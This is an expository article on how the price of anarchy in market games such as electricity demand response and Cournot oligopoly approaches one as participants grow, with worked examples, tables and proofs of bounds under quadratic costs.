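# How the price of anarchy in market games falls toward one as the number of participants grows

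## What is a market game, and what does the price of anarchy measure?

A market game is a model of a market in which each participant knows that its own bid or quantity moves the price. The price of anarchy is the total cost that participants reach when each pursues its own gain, divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of one means that self-interest adds nothing to the total cost, and a value of 1.25 means that it adds a quarter. In many models the ratio falls toward one as participants join, which fits an old intuition that a trader in a large crowd has little power over the price. In some games, however, the ratio rises with every newcomer.

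### A utility buys flexibility

Suppose an electricity utility learns that supply and demand will not match later in the day, so it pays its customers to change their consumption or generation by a fixed total amount. Chen, Shomalzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *A Network-Constrained Demand Response Game for Procuring Energy Balancing Services*, model this situation with N consumers who can each adjust, for example by starting a generator or interrupting a load. Consumer n provides an adjustment $x_n$, the adjustments must add up to the required total $x_{\text{tot}}$, and the utility pays everyone the same price λ per unit. Johari and Tsitsiklis, in *Parameterized Supply Function Bidding*, study the same problem with firms that compete to meet a fixed demand at a single price.

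Providing flexibility costs consumer n an amount $C_n(x_n)$, in fuel or in discomfort. Each consumer wants its cost, net of what the utility pays, to be as small as possible:

$$J_n = C_n(x_n) - \lambda x_n$$

The participants submit supply function bids, which specify a quantity for every price. As a result, when a participant withholds a unit, the others have to supply it, and the price rises by a fixed amount γ, called the price impact.

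In a version with two participants, the utility needs 12 megawatt-hours (MWh). Providing x MWh costs participant 1 x²/2 dollars and participant 2 3x²/2 dollars, so the next MWh costs participant 1 about x dollars and participant 2 about 3x dollars. The price impact is one dollar per MWh.

The social optimum is the feasible split with the lowest total cost. Here participant 1 provides 9 MWh and participant 2 provides 3. The next unit would cost each of them 9 dollars, so no shift between them would save anything. The total cost is 40.5 + 13.5 = 54 dollars.

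A price-taker treats the price as given and supplies until the next unit costs exactly that price. If both participants behave this way, a price of 9 dollars brings forth 9 MWh and 3 MWh, which is just what the utility needs. This outcome is the price-taking equilibrium, also called a Wardrop equilibrium, and in this market it coincides with the social optimum. (It does not do so in every market.)

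A price-maker accounts for its own effect on the price. At the optimum, participant 1 receives 81 dollars, bears a cost of 40.5 and keeps 40.5. If it offers 6 MWh instead, participant 2 supplies the difference, the price rises from 9 to 12 dollars per MWh, and participant 1 keeps 72 − 18 = 54 dollars. Participant 1 earns more by withholding, so the optimum is not an equilibrium among price-makers.

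A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. Here, participant 1 provides 8 MWh and participant 2 provides 4, at a price of 16 dollars per MWh. Participant 1 makes a profit of 96 dollars. If it provided 7 or 9 MWh instead, the price would move to 17 or 15 dollars and its profit would fall to 94.5. Participant 2 makes 40 dollars at the equilibrium and would make 37.5 if it provided 1 MWh more or less.

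Total cost at the equilibrium is 32 + 24 = 56 dollars, 2 dollars more than necessary, because the cheaper participant held back one unit that the more expensive one had to provide. The price also rises from 9 to 16 dollars, and the utility's payment from 108 to 192 dollars. The price of anarchy includes only the costs of providing the energy, so it leaves out the extra payment, which is a loss to the utility and a gain to the participants. Measuring the effect on the utility's bill requires a different index. Chen, Shomalzadeh and colleagues use the Lerner index, which measures how far the price is above the competitive level.

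### The ratio, with the worst equilibrium on top

Write G for a market, E(G) for its set of equilibrium allocations and F(G) for its set of feasible ones. Then

$$\text{PoA}(G) = \frac{\max_{x \in E(G)} \sum_n C_n(x_n)}{\min_{x \in F(G)} \sum_n C_n(x_n)}$$

For the two participants above this is 56/54, or about 1.037.

The computer scientists Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed this ratio in *Worst-case equilibria* (1999) for users who share network links without coordinating. They called it the coordination ratio. The name "price of anarchy" dates from 2001, and they adopted it in the 2009 journal version of their paper.

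The maximum in the numerator matters when a market has several equilibria. Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, a ratio that Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues named the price of stability in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*. They use this ratio because a designer who can propose an outcome for participants to accept or leave will propose the best equilibrium.

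The price of anarchy and the price of stability can differ greatly. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, give an example in which N participants all need the same connection and can choose between two cables. One cable costs N dollars and the other slightly more than one dollar, and the users of a cable split its cost equally. Everyone using the cheap cable is both the optimum and an equilibrium. But everyone using the expensive cable is also an equilibrium, because each participant pays one dollar and would pay slightly more by moving alone to the cheap one. The price of stability is therefore one, while the price of anarchy is roughly N and so grows with the number of participants.

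Chen, Shomalzadeh and colleagues prove that the utility's market has only one equilibrium of the kind they study, so the worst equilibrium is also the best.

### One name, three quantities

Writers use "price of anarchy" for three different things, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another.

The formula above gives the *single-market ratio*, the ratio for one market in which every cost is known. It depends heavily on the details of the market. If both participants in the example had the same cost function, the equal split would be both the equilibrium and the optimum, and the ratio would be exactly one even with only two participants. If instead participant 1's cost were x²/200, the ratio would be nearly 13, with the bidding rule, the requirement and N unchanged.

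The *class ratio* is the worst single-market ratio among all markets of size N in some class $\mathcal{G}_N$:

$$\text{PoA}_N = \sup_{G \in \mathcal{G}_N} \text{PoA}(G)$$

Theorists in computer science usually mean the class ratio when they refer to the price of anarchy. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, for instance, showed that the class ratio for two identical links is 3/2 for any number of participants, where the cost is the expected traffic on the busier link. A class ratio is a guarantee only for the games in its class, and how the class is defined can matter more than N. Among markets like the example, with two participants, quadratic costs, and marginal costs that rise by between 1 and 3 dollars with each MWh, the worst ratio is 1.037. Without the lower limit of 1, there is no worst market, because the ratio grows without bound as participant 1's cost approaches zero.

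In congestion games, participants choose among resources that get slower as more of them use the same one. If each resource's delay has the form ax + b, where x is the number of participants using it and neither a nor b is negative, the price of anarchy never exceeds 5/2. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, point out that some ordinary resources don't meet this condition. A machine that needs one second for its first task and two for every later one has delay 2x − 1, which is positive whenever there is at least one task but has a negative b. If such delays are allowed, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even in games with two participants who have two options each.

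The *limit* is the value that either ratio approaches as N grows indefinitely. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Approaching Prosumer Social Optimum via Energy Sharing with Proof of Convergence*, study households that both produce and consume electricity and trade it among themselves. They prove that if the households' costs, benefits and capacities stay within bounds that do not depend on N, the ratio differs from one by at most C/(N − 1), where C is a constant. The limit is then one. The limit alone does not guarantee a ratio near one in a market of ten. If C were 20, for example, the bound at N = 10 would exclude nothing.

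The limit does not have to be one, either. The same paper has a toy game in which each participant bids 0 or 1. A bid of 0 always earns one unit more than a bid of 1, whatever the others do, but everyone earns three units more if somebody else bids 1. So everyone bids 0, and together they earn N. The best possible total is 4N − 2, reached when exactly two participants bid 1. The paper gives 4(N − 1), the total when only one does, but the limit is the same. Equilibrium profit is a third of the best possible with two participants and falls toward a quarter as N grows.

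Convergence to one carries over between the three quantities in one direction only. If the class ratio tends to one, so does the single-market ratio along every sequence of growing markets in the class. But the single-market ratio may tend to one along a particular sequence while other markets of the same size still have ratios well above one.

### Costs, welfare and values below one

The toy game gave a value below one because it compares profits, where more is better. Under the convention Roughgarden and Tardos state, the ratio is at least one for costs, since an equilibrium can't cost less than the optimum, and at most one for benefits, since an equilibrium can't produce more than the optimum. They define the ratio only for quantities that are never negative. The benefit version is often called efficiency and written as a percentage, so 95% efficiency means that equilibrium welfare is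 95% of the best possible.

The price of anarchy can be confusing when costs are negative. Chen, Zhao and colleagues define a household's net cost as its production cost minus the benefit it gets from consumption. This is normally negative, because electricity is worth more to people than it costs to make. They still use the formula for costs, which divides the worst equilibrium's cost by the optimum's. If the optimum has a net cost of −100 and the worst equilibrium has one of −95, the equilibrium is worse, but the minus signs cancel and the ratio is 0.95. This ratio is equivalent to an efficiency of 95%, and it approaches one from below, whereas the utility's ratio approaches one from above.

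This works only when both numbers are negative. With an optimum of −10 and an equilibrium of +5, the formula gives −0.5, which is meaningless. Chen, Zhao and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that every household has a negative net cost on its own and proving that trading leaves no household worse off.

### What a small denominator does

A participant decides by comparing its options, so a cost that is the same under every option cannot affect its decision, but it does affect the ratio. The table adds a fixed amount to each participant's cost in the two-participant market above. A positive amount could be the rent on a meter, and a negative one a fixed benefit from taking part. The bids, the price and the split of 8 and 4 MWh are the same in every row.

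| Fixed amount per participant (dollars) | Total cost at equilibrium | Total cost at optimum | Price of anarchy | Gap per participant (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 156 | 154 | 1.013 | 1 |
| 0 | 56 | 54 | 1.037 | 1 |
| −26 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −27 | 2 | 0 | undefined | 1 |
| −30 | −4 | −6 | 0.67 | 1 |

The same behaviour, wasting the same two dollars, can give a ratio close to one or a ratio of two. Piliouras and colleagues point out that adding an amount to a participant's cost changes the ratio but not anyone's incentives or the way participants learn over time, provided the amount depends only on what the others do. They conclude that the ratio partly depends on how someone chose to write the costs down. Dollars spent on fuel have a natural zero, so a ratio of 1.04 is a fact about the market, but scores for inconvenience or preference have no such zero, and a ratio built on them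 can be nearly anything. Piliouras and colleagues also note that the framework assumes costs are exact measurements.

The row with an optimum of zero describes a case that does occur. Amar (2026), in *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition*, computed every equilibrium of 92 small travel-planning games and found four in which the optimal cost was zero, meaning that no traveller got in another's way or had to take a less-preferred route. In one of them, four travellers can reach an equilibrium with costs of 3, 0, 0 and 0, so the ratio has a zero denominator. Roughgarden and Tardos set the ratio to infinity in such a case and to one when both costs are zero, while Amar leaves zero over zero undefined. Adding a small fixed cost ε to every traveller's options makes the denominator positive, but the ratio then depends on ε. It becomes 1 + 3/(4ε), which is 1.75 for ε = 1 and 76 for ε = 0.01, although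 the equilibrium costs exactly 3 more than the optimum in both cases.

The cheapest remedy is to read the ratio beside the absolute gap per participant, the last column of the table:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_n C_n(x_n^{\text{eq}}) - \sum_n C_n(x_n^{\text{opt}})\right) = (\text{PoA} - 1) \times \frac{\text{optimal cost}}{N}$$

Without the division by N, this gap is the deadweight loss, which Chen, Shomalzadeh and colleagues report alongside the price of anarchy. *An Energy Sharing Game with Generalized Demand Bidding* (2019), on trade between households, also uses an average cost difference and the ratio. Adding the same constant to the equilibrium and optimal values doesn't change the gap, and the gap is still defined when the optimum is zero.

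The gap also has a defect, which matters when N changes. If the utility needs 12 MWh however many participants there are, then with two hundred of them each supplies very little and can waste very little, so the gap per participant shrinks even if the market is no better at finding the cheap suppliers. The ratio would show this lack of improvement. If instead the optimal cost per participant grows with N, the ratio can approach one while the gap per participant stays the same or even widens.

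## Why does strategic behaviour cost less in a larger market?

In the two-participant market, participant 1 provided 8 MWh at the equilibrium and 9 at the optimum. One more unit would have brought in the price λ, but it would also have lowered the price by γ on every unit that participant 1 was already selling. A price-maker therefore stops at the quantity where its marginal cost, the cost of the next unit, equals the price minus that effect:

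$$C_n'(x_n) = \lambda - \gamma x_n$$

At the equilibrium price of 16 dollars, participant 1's marginal cost is 16 − 8 = 8 dollars and participant 2's is 16 − 4 = 12 dollars. The amount subtracted, γxₙ, is the markup, which a price-taker leaves out. If the markup shrinks, price-makers behave more like price-takers.

### Holding back pays less

When more participants can replace a withheld unit, each has to produce less extra and the price rises less. Suppose the utility's market grows tenfold, with ten participants of each kind and a requirement of 120 MWh. The price-taking price is still 9 dollars, but withholding one MWh now raises it by only 1/19 of a dollar, because nineteen others share the extra production. If everyone else behaves as a price-taker, participant 1 can gain 13.50 dollars by withholding in the small market, but at most about 10 cents in the large one.

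In other markets γ stays the same and each participant's own quantity shrinks instead. A seller with little to sell gains little from a higher price, so the markup still falls.

### Small distortions cost very little

Total cost is flat near the optimum. If participant 1 provides d MWh less than its optimal 9, and participant 2 provides d more than its optimal 3, the total cost is

$$\frac{(9-d)^2}{2} + \frac{3(3+d)^2}{2} = 54 + 2d^2$$

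The loss has no linear term in d because both marginal costs are 9 dollars at the optimum, so moving a very small amount of energy saves about as much as it costs. Moving 1 MWh wastes 2 dollars, moving half a MWh wastes 50 cents, and moving a tenth of a MWh wastes 2 cents. So if the distortion shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N².

This holds only if costs are smooth and marginal costs are equal at the optimum. If one supplier can produce any amount at 5 dollars a unit and another at 6, every unit the second makes wastes a full dollar, however few it makes.

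### Cournot's example

The oldest model of this kind is the one that the French economist Augustin Cournot published in 1838. N firms sell the same good and each chooses how much to produce. Let the price be A − Q, where Q is total output, and let every firm have the same constant marginal cost c, which is below A. Firm n earns (A − Q − c)xₙ, and it stops expanding when

$$A - Q - c - x_n = 0$$

This is the earlier condition with γ = 1. It is the same for every firm, so all of them produce the same amount x, and Q = Nx gives

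$$x = \frac{A-c}{N+1}, \qquad \text{price} = c + \frac{A-c}{N+1}$$

Welfare here is what the goods are worth to buyers minus what they cost to make. It is highest when Q = A − c, since buyers value every unit up to that point at more than c. The firms fall short of this total by (A − c)/(N + 1). The first missing unit would have been worth (A − c)/(N + 1) more than its cost, and the last would have been worth nothing extra, so the loss is a triangle with area ½((A − c)/(N + 1))². The best possible welfare is ½(A − c)². Dividing one by the other gives

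$$\text{efficiency} = 1 - \frac{1}{(N+1)^2}$$

The table uses A = 100 and c = 40. Its last column would be the same for any other values.

| Firms (N) | Output per firm | Price | Markup as a share of the price | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 70 | 43% | 75% |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 33% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 20% | 97.2% |
| 10 | 5.45 | 45.45 | 12% | 99.2% |

A second firm removes more than half of the loss that a monopoly causes.

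Strategic behaviour can cost less in a larger market even if the firms don't become small. If the number of buyers grows along with the number of firms, so that the price is A − Q/N, each firm's output rises toward A − c instead of falling toward zero. But each unit a firm adds now lowers the price by only 1/N, so the markup is again (A − c)/(N + 1), and efficiency at each N is the same as when the number of buyers is fixed.

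Xavier Vives found the same rates for firms with rising marginal costs in *Information Aggregation, Strategic Behaviour and Efficiency in Cournot Markets* (1998). The effect of market power on prices falls as 1/N, and the welfare loss per head falls as 1/N². The firms also have private information, and the loss from that falls only as 1/N, so private information, not strategic behaviour, causes most of the remaining loss in a large enough market.

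### A large markup can go with no loss

The fourth column of the table is the Lerner index, the markup divided by the price. With ten firms, the markup is still 12% of the price, while welfare is less than 1% below its maximum. Most of the markup is a transfer from buyers to firms. The welfare loss comes only from the units that nobody makes because the price is too high.

When the total quantity is fixed, there are no such units, and strategic behaviour wastes money only if markups differ between participants. In the original example, the markups were 8 and 4 dollars, which left the marginal costs 4 dollars apart. Suppose instead that both participants in the utility's market have the cost x²/2. Each provides 6 MWh at a marginal cost of 6 dollars and adds a markup of 6 dollars, so the price is 12 dollars and the Lerner index is 50%. The utility pays 144 dollars, twice the price-taking amount,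 but nothing is wasted and the price of anarchy is exactly one.

Withholding does more damage when the missing units are expensive to replace. In *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading*, Eschenbaum and Greber (2026) simulate households that trade solar power with one another and buy any shortfall from the grid. Households with batteries hold back power in the evening because selling more would lower the price they receive. This raises the group's grid bill by about 6% compared with price-taking. As in Cournot's table, a few sellers are enough to remove most of the loss, in this case three owners sharing the storage instead of one. The exact figures depend on the simulated households and the platform's pricing rule.

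### From Cournot to whole economies

In Cournot's model, firms sell one good to buyers who never act strategically. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, study whether price-taking is reasonable when consumers trade goods they own and all of them can manipulate prices. A consumer can generally gain by misstating what they would buy at each price, because this can shift prices in their favour. Postlewaite and Roberts prove that the most any one consumer can gain this way goes to zero as the number of consumers grows.

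The theorem assumes that the economy either grows by replication, adding exact copies of its existing consumers, or approaches a limit economy at which equilibrium prices are continuous. Continuity means that a small change in who is trading cannot make prices jump. Without it, a consumer might still move the price a lot by misstating a small demand. The theorem concerns one person's gain, so it does not measure the total loss to everyone.

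Johansen (1977), in *Price-Taking Behavior*, replied that this justification and the other approaches complement one another. A second approach is to check whether the equilibrium itself converges to the price-taking one. Koutsougeras, in *Price Taking as the Asymptotic Limit of Strategic Behavior*, does this for an economy with a trading post for each good, where people bring goods to sell and place bids, and the price is total bids divided by total offers. He measures how far each person's marginal trade-off between two goods is from the ratio of their prices. This difference is zero for a price-taker.

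Earlier proofs for such games mostly relied on replication and on equilibria in which identical people act identically. Koutsougeras needs neither. If people's endowments have an upper limit, the average endowment of every good stays above zero, and every good keeps trading, then the share of people whose difference exceeds any given size goes to zero as N grows. To get the same result for every person, he also assumes that preferences and endowments come from a compact set and that the average amount of each good on offer stays above some positive level. The difference then shrinks at least as fast as a constant over N.

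The condition about trade matters because someone who bids for a good that nobody else offers gets nothing. A market can therefore stay closed at an equilibrium even if many people want to trade in it, and adding people doesn't necessarily open it.

All of these results assume that participants meet only once. Firms that meet repeatedly might keep prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts the others. Green shows in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* that this strategy fails when there are many firms, unless they have extraordinarily precise information, because they can't observe any single firm well enough to punish it.

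### Cournot competition can still be very inefficient

The formula 1 − 1/(N + 1)² depends on straight-line demand and identical firms. *Efficiency Loss in Cournot Games* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2005) loosens the first assumption by allowing any smooth demand curve that gets steeper as output rises. All firms still have the same cost function, which can be any convex one (one whose marginal cost never falls). The loss is at most 1/(2N + 1), or 4.8% for ten firms, compared with 0.8% in Cournot's example. This bound shrinks more slowly because it allows for demand that is nearly flat up to the quantity sold. Buyers then get almost no benefit beyond what they pay, so total welfare is little more than the firms' markup, and the welfare lost on the units firms hold back is a larger share of it.

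If demand has a kink, equilibrium efficiency has no lower bound above zero. *Efficiency loss in a Cournot oligopoly with convex market demand* (Tsitsiklis and Xu, 2014) gives an example with two firms. The price is 1 as long as total output is at most 1, and beyond that it drops by 100 for each extra unit. Firm 1 has a marginal cost of 1, and firm 2's total cost is x². At the optimum, each firm produces half a unit, and welfare is 0.25. But there is an equilibrium in which firm 2 produces only 0.01, because producing more would lower the price sharply, and firm 1 produces the other 0.99 at no profit. Welfare is then 0.0099, or 4% of the optimum. The price and total output are the same as at the optimum, but firm 1 produces nearly everything, even though firm 2 could produce half of it at lower cost. With a steeper drop in price, efficiency can be arbitrarily close to zero.

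Adding firms does not necessarily reduce the efficiency loss. Johari and Tsitsiklis construct a market with a kink in which all N firms are identical and efficiency goes to zero as N grows, from about 19% with ten firms to 2% with a hundred. Nearly all the firms could produce more at no cost, but each produces only 1/N² units because the price would fall to zero if total output rose by another 1/N² units. A single firm produces the rest, and most of its output costs as much per unit as the price. In this market, the price impact relative to the price grows with N.

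Tsitsiklis and Xu obtain a guarantee by assuming that demand is convex, so the price falls steeply at first and then levels off. Let r be the slope of the demand curve at the Cournot equilibrium divided by its average slope between there and the optimum. A high r is bad because a steep slope at the equilibrium gives firms a reason to hold back output, and a gentle slope beyond it means that many worthwhile units go unmade. The ratio is 1 for straight-line demand and at least 1 for any convex demand.

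To find the worst case, they replace each firm's cost curve with a straight line that has the same marginal cost as at the equilibrium, and they replace the demand curve with two straight segments that meet there. They prove that neither change can raise efficiency. Minimising over the few numbers that remain shows that efficiency is at least

$$f(r) = \frac{\varphi^2 + 2}{\varphi^2 + 2\varphi + r}, \qquad \varphi = \max\left\{\frac{2 - r + \sqrt{r^2 - 4r + 12}}{2},\ 1\right\}$$

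The lower bound on efficiency is 2/3 for r = 1 and 1/2 for r = 3. For r of 3 or more it equals 3/(3 + r), so it falls to 10% at r = 27 and approaches zero as r increases. For demand of the form A − B log Q, r is at most about 2.72, so efficiency is at least 52%. Tsitsiklis and Xu do not know whether markets with r above 1 can have efficiency as low as the bound.

N does not appear in the formula, so the guarantee is no better for a thousand firms than for two. It is higher, at 75%, for a monopolist facing straight-line demand. *Competition and Efficiency in Congested Markets* has a similar result for companies that sell access to congested routes. If an empty route causes no delay, efficiency is at least 5/6, and this bound is exact even with arbitrarily many companies. Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues note in *Efficiency Guarantees in Large Markets*, a study of auctions, that a large market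 can often contain a small, inefficient one.

With straight-line demand, Johari and Tsitsiklis show that a market's efficiency can fall toward the 2/3 limit as the market grows. In one such market, the price is 90 − Q dollars, where Q is total output. Firm 1 produces for free, and each of its N − 1 rivals has a marginal cost of 30(N − 2)/(N − 1) dollars. Efficiency is 88.9% with two firms, 77.8% with three and 69.1% with ten, and it approaches 66.7% as N grows. At every N, firm 1 sells 30 units, the rivals together sell another 30, and the price is 30 dollars. Each rival becomes tiny and behaves almost like a price-taker, but firm 1 still supplies half the market at the same markup.

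## How is the price of anarchy bounded when costs are quadratic?

In the utility's market, the Nash equilibrium also solves an ordinary minimisation problem, which differs by a single term from the problem of finding the social optimum. That term gives an upper bound on the price of anarchy in three steps. When costs are quadratic, it also gives the exact value, which is much closer to one than the bound.

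Quadratic costs have the form

$$C_n(x_n) = \tfrac{1}{2}a_n x_n^2 + b_n x_n$$

Participant n's marginal cost, the cost of its next unit, is $a_n x_n + b_n$. It starts at $b_n$ and rises by $a_n$ with each unit.

### How far one bid moves the price

In the game of Chen, Shomalzadeh and colleagues, each participant submits a supply function $x_n = \alpha\lambda + \beta_n$. The utility sets the price sensitivity α, which is the same for everyone, and participant n chooses only $\beta_n$. A higher $\beta_n$ means a larger offer at every price. The utility then picks the price at which the offers add up to the requirement:

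$$\lambda = \frac{x_{\text{tot}} - \sum_m \beta_m}{\alpha N}$$

If participant n withholds one unit, the other N − 1 participants replace it, each providing α more units for every extra dollar on the price. The price therefore rises by

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\alpha(N-1)}$$

The two-participant market has α = 1, which is why its price impact was one dollar per MWh.

At the equilibrium, each participant's marginal cost and markup again add up to the price:

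$$C_n'(x_n) + \gamma x_n = \lambda$$

With quadratic costs, a price-taker provides $(\lambda - b_n)/a_n$ and a price-maker provides $(\lambda - b_n)/(a_n + \gamma)$. Strategic bidding thus has the same effect as adding γ to the slope of each participant's marginal cost. In the two-participant market, the slopes of 1 and 3 become 2 and 4, so the cheaper participant provides 8 of the 12 MWh instead of the efficient 9, and the other provides 4 instead of 3.

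### The equilibrium minimises the wrong total

Consider the problem of choosing quantities that add up to $x_{\text{tot}}$ and minimise

$$\sum_n \left( C_n(x_n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma x_n^2 \right)$$

At the solution, shifting a little of the allocation from one participant to another cannot lower the total modified cost, so $C_n'(x_n) + \gamma x_n$ must have the same value for every participant. This is the equilibrium condition, and the common value is the price. The total is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum and the market has only one equilibrium allocation. Chen, Shomalzadeh and colleagues describe the modified cost as a fake cost function that a participant submits to earn more.

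The social optimum minimises the true costs alone, and strategic behaviour only adds the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sum_n x_n^2$ to that objective. Because the quantities have a fixed sum, the penalty is smallest when everyone provides the same amount, so it pulls the allocation toward an equal split. This raises the total true cost only when an equal split is not optimal.

The equivalence also holds when there are limits on participants' capacity, power lines and voltages, as there are in the paper. Shared limits make the market a generalized Nash game, in which the bids open to one participant depend on what the others bid. Such games can have many equilibria. Chen, Shomalzadeh and colleagues study the variational equilibrium, in which a shared limit burdens all participants equally, and prove that its allocation minimises the penalised total under the same limits that apply to the optimum.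 Their efficiency result covers this equilibrium, not the worst one, a distinction that matters only when a shared limit binds.

Limits on how much a participant can provide can remove the loss. If participant 1 could provide at most 7 MWh, both minimisation problems would give a split of 7 and 5 MWh, so the price of anarchy would be one.

Their theorem that a unique equilibrium exists assumes that α is below 2/(κ(N − 1)), where κ is the steepest slope that any marginal cost can have. They remark that uniqueness does not need this assumption. When no limits bind, existence doesn't need it either, because the penalised problem has a solution and the bids $\beta_n = x_n - \alpha\lambda$ produce it. They make the assumption for their bidding algorithm, but it also keeps γ above κ/2 however many participants join. Whether the price impact shrinks as the market grows therefore depends on how the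 operator sets α.

### A bound in three steps

Let $x^*$ be the equilibrium and $\bar{x}$ the social optimum. The proof by Chen, Shomalzadeh and colleagues is one line long:

$$\sum_n C_n(x_n^*) \;<\; \sum_n \left( C_n(x_n^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma (x_n^*)^2 \right) \;\le\; \sum_n \left( C_n(\bar{x}_n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma \bar{x}_n^2 \right)$$

The strict inequality holds because somebody provides a positive amount, so the penalty is positive. The weak inequality holds because $x^*$ minimises the penalised total among all feasible allocations, and $\bar{x}$ is one of them. Dividing both ends by the optimal cost and replacing γ with 1/(α(N − 1)) gives

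$$\text{PoA} < 1 + \frac{\sum_n \bar{x}_n^2}{2\alpha(N-1)\sum_n C_n(\bar{x}_n)}$$

The proof holds for any convex costs that are positive whenever a participant provides something, not only quadratic ones. The right-hand side of the bound depends only on the optimum, so an analyst who knows the costs can evaluate it without solving the game.

In the 12 MWh market, the true cost at the equilibrium is 56 dollars. Adding the equilibrium's penalty of 40 dollars gives 96, and the penalised total at the optimum is 54 + 45 = 99. Since 56 < 96 ≤ 99, the price of anarchy is at most 99/54, or about 1.83. Its actual value is 56/54, or about 1.037. The bound is loose mostly because it drops the 40-dollar penalty at the equilibrium but keeps the 45-dollar penalty at the optimum.

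If α stays fixed and each new participant has the same need and the same kind of cost as the existing ones, the sum of squares and the optimal cost both grow in proportion to N. Their ratio therefore stays constant, and the bound approaches one at the rate 1/(N − 1).

### The true loss shrinks faster

A sharper bound, which does not appear in the paper, follows from keeping both penalties. Rearranging the weak inequality gives

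$$\sum_n C_n(x_n^*) - \sum_n C_n(\bar{x}_n) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\left( \sum_n \bar{x}_n^2 - \sum_n (x_n^*)^2 \right)$$

In the 12 MWh market the right-hand side is 5 dollars, against a true loss of 2.

Let $\Delta_n = \bar{x}_n - x_n^*$ be the amount that participant n holds back, and let $v_n = \bar{x}_n - x_{\text{tot}}/N$ be the distance between its optimal quantity and the average. The $\Delta_n$ add up to zero, because both allocations meet the same requirement. Expanding the squares and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

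$$\text{loss} \le \gamma \sum_n v_n \Delta_n \le \gamma \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_n v_n^2}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_n \Delta_n^2}$$

Now suppose that every participant's marginal cost rises by at least m dollars with each unit, a property called strong convexity. For quadratic costs, m is the smallest $a_n$. Moving away from the optimum by $\Delta_n$ must then cost at least $\tfrac{1}{2}m\sum_n\Delta_n^2$. Since the loss is at least this much and at most the expression above, $\sqrt{\sum_n\Delta_n^2}$ can't be larger than $2\gamma\sqrt{\sum_n v_n^2}/m$. Putting that back into the upper limit gives

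$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\gamma^2}{m}\sum_n v_n^2 \le \frac{2\gamma^2}{m}\sum_n \bar{x}_n^2$$

The price impact now appears squared, so for fixed α, constant need per participant and an m that does not fall, the price of anarchy approaches one at the rate 1/N² rather than 1/N. The faster rate again comes from the flatness of total cost near the optimum.

The version with $v_n$ also explains why the published bound can be very loose when all participants are identical. Every $v_n$ is then zero, so the price of anarchy is exactly one at any N. With costs of x²/2 and α = 1, the published bound is N/(N − 1), which is 2 in a market of two.

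A market with two types of participant shows the difference in rates. Let half of the N participants have cost ½x² and the other half x², let the requirement be N units, and let α = 1. Each pair of one cheap and one expensive participant then provides two units. At the optimum the marginal costs x and 2x are equal, so the cheap participant provides 4/3 and the expensive one 2/3, at a cost of 8/9 + 4/9 = 4/3 per pair.

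At the equilibrium the slopes are 1 + γ and 2 + γ, with γ = 1/(N − 1). The cheap participant provides

$$\frac{2(2N-1)}{3N-1} = \frac{4}{3} - \frac{2}{3(3N-1)}$$

Moving d units within a pair from the cheap participant to the expensive one wastes 3d²/2 dollars. With d = 2/(3(3N − 1)), the waste is 2/(3(3N − 1)²) per pair. Dividing by the optimal cost of 4/3 gives

$$\text{PoA} = 1 + \frac{1}{2(3N-1)^2}$$

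The published bound for the same market is 1 + 5/(6(N − 1)), and the bound with $v_n$ is 1 + 1/(3(N − 1)²).

| Participants (N) | Exact price of anarchy | Bound with $v_n$ | Published bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.33 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 1.0006 | 1.004 | 1.093 |
| 100 | 1.000006 | 1.00003 | 1.008 |

With a hundred participants, the published bound allows a loss about 1,500 times as large as the true loss. The bound is still valid, but treating it as an estimate would greatly overstate how many participants the market needs to be nearly efficient.

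The linear terms $b_n$ have been zero so far. If everyone has the same slope a and only the $b_n$ differ, the equilibrium shrinks each participant's distance from the average quantity by the factor a/(a + γ), and the loss is exactly

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{2a(a+\gamma)^2}\sum_n (b_n - b_{\text{avg}})^2$$

where $b_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of the $b_n$. So participants with equal slopes still lose something if their marginal costs start at different levels. A linear term that is the same for everyone does nothing to the loss but enlarges the total cost. If each MWh in the two-participant market cost an extra 10 dollars, the price of anarchy would fall from 1.037 to 176/174, or 1.011, with the same 2 dollars wasted. Linear terms make up most of the cost in the simulations of Chen, Shomalzadeh and colleagues, which helps to keep the ratios there close to one.

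### When participants can buy as well as sell

In *An Energy Sharing Game with Generalized Demand Bidding*, households can buy as well as sell, unlike in the utility's market, where everyone sells. The utility asks each household for its own load reduction $r_n$, and the households can trade these obligations. Household $n$ provides $x_n$ itself and sells the difference $t_n = x_n - r_n$, which is negative if it buys. The paper writes bids as purchases, with a negative price sensitivity, and the cost as $cp^2 + dp$. Reversing the signs gives the familiar bid $t_n = \alpha\lambda + \beta_n$. The cost is quadratic with $a_n = 2c$, and the trades add up to zero.

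The price impact is again γ = 1/(α(N − 1)), because N − 1 others still respond to the price. But a household now cares about the price only to the extent that it trades, so it stops adjusting where

$$C_n'(x_n) + \gamma t_n = \lambda$$

A seller stops producing while its marginal cost is still below the price. A buyer keeps producing for itself after its marginal cost exceeds the price, because buying more would raise the price of everything it buys. The equilibrium minimises $\sum_n (C_n(x_n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t_n^2)$, whose second term penalises the traded quantity, so the market ends up with too little trade.

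Averaging the condition over all households cancels the $t_n$, so the price equals the average marginal cost. The $t_n$ don't cancel in the utility's market because nobody buys there. The price in that market was 16 dollars, the sum of an average marginal cost of 10 dollars and an average markup of 6 dollars.

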